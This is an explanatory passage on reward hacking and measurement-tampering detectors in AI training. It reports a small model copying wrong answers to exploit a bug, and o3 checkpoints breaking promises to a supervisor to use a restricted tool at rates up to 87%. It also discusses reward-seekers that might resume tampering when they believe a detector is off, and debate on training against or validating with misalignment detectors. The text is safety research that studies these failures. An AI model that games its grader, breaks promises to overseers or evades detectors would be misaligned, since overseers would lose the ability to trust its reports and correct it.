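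Some experiments reveal little about hidden tampering because the cheating is too obvious. In a small study reported on a forum, a model learned to exploit a planted bug by copying a wrong answer from the prompt. A probe detected this with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the prompt caught every case. The author then changed the scoring so that a copied answer without working earned nothing, hoping the model would learn to invent working that led to the wrong answer. Instead, it learned to do the arithmetic honestly, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. These were single runs of a very small model, but they illustrate a general difficulty. Training reinforces only behaviour that a model already produces occasionally, so a small model may never learn cheating that takes a probe to detect.

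### What the trained policy is seeking

If the detector works and the policy stops tampering, the policy may be optimizing for the outcome itself or for whatever it predicts the reward process will score highly. Its behaviour is the same in both cases as long as the detector is accurate and in use.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the automated process that scores its output) and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can hack its reward without being a reward-seeker, for instance by habitually skipping difficult tests.

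Their method tries to change what a model believes about the grader. They write documents in the style of news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and fine-tune two copies of the model on opposite versions. One copy might learn that the grader prefers a certain coding style *f* and users prefer the opposite style, while the other copy learns the reverse. The researchers then give both copies ordinary tasks and compute

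grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f*) − (rate of *f* when the grader prefers the opposite).

A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap, because the users' preference is always the opposite of the grader's. The method uses fine-tuning because a model may recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test and respond to what the tester seems to want.

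Højmark and colleagues applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the degree to which the models favored one over the other changed comparatively little. Training therefore made the models more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

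The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it could not finish the task without it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the roles are reversed. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
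|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the early version, both rates were well below the rate before fine-tuning, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either rate alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern on a task that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

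To check the method, the researchers used models that others had trained to hack their rewards. This training raised the average grader gap for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 33 to 86 points on one coding style. The gap changed far less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had picked up hacking less strongly.

A tampering detector would be part of the grader. A reward-seeking policy would stop tampering because it expected to be caught, and might start again if it came to believe that the detector was off or easy to fool. Penalising it for tampering might teach it only which tricks the detector catches. Højmark and colleagues make the more general point that alignment training may change what a model believes about the reward without changing its preferences.

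These results don't show that adding a detector to the reward would make a model more reward-seeking. The o3 run contained no tampering detector, and the researchers planted the beliefs and forced a conflict between the grader and someone else. The models also came from a run without safety training, so the results may not hold for the o3 that OpenAI released. The late version broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A reward-seeker can behave well under a grader it believes is accurate, so a good detector could still protect the outcome during training. The danger is greater after training, when the model may have reason to believe that nobody is checking.

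### A detector kept for checking

A developer could avoid some of these problems by leaving the detector out of the reward and using it only on the finished policy. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a forum post from 2025, argues for this with an example. Developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, and each idea has a 10% chance of working. They also have a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail, but a small change to a misaligned AI is enough to make it pass.

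If the developers train the AI to pass the test, the small change is the easiest solution. The AI will pass, but the chance that it is aligned probably stays at about 10%. If they instead train AIs without the test, discard those that fail and try another idea, then out of every 100 AIs, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones will pass, so an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

The calculation assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. A reader pointed out that they may be correlated. Many ideas might work if alignment is easy, and almost none if it is hard. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the developers keep trying until an AI passes, one eventually will in either case. The chance that it is aligned is then still 10%, so testing has not helped. They would do better to consider how many AIs failed before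 one passed.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects the idea that a test is always better kept out of training. It uses Bayes' rule in the form

odds of alignment after passing = (P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)) × odds of alignment before the test.

In the example, passing the test multiplies the odds that an AI is aligned by 9, from 1:9 to even. If training on the test makes every AI pass, passing no longer changes the odds, and the test is useless as a check. But the training may also make more of the AIs aligned. If it raised the aligned share from 10% to 60%, the developers would be better off than with the 50% they got from checking. According to the reply, this is most plausible early in training, if a model's values form before it can fake the test.

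Discarding AIs is also expensive. In the example, only 18% of them pass, so the developers need between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes. If each run costs 10 billion dollars, the figure given in the reply, the average cost is about 56 billion dollars.

If the detector for measurement tampering is left out of the reward, the reward again depends only on the measurements, so on a hard task nearly every policy might learn to tamper. The detector could warn the developer but would not train the next policy to behave differently. The original post acknowledges a similar limit. If 1% of AIs are aligned, and aligned ones are twice as likely to pass, an AI that passes still has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. Putting the detector into the reward changes the incentive, but the developer can no longer treat a good score as independent evidence that the policy is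 honest.

One compromise is to train against one detector and keep another for checking. Wong and colleagues tested something close to this with three of their runs. The judge used in the reward lost 43% of its accuracy during training, and three judges not used in those runs lost between 30% and 34% on the same outputs. The researchers suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have lost less. The compromise can work only if the two detectors make different mistakes, and an overseer of measurement tampering has no labels to check whether they do.
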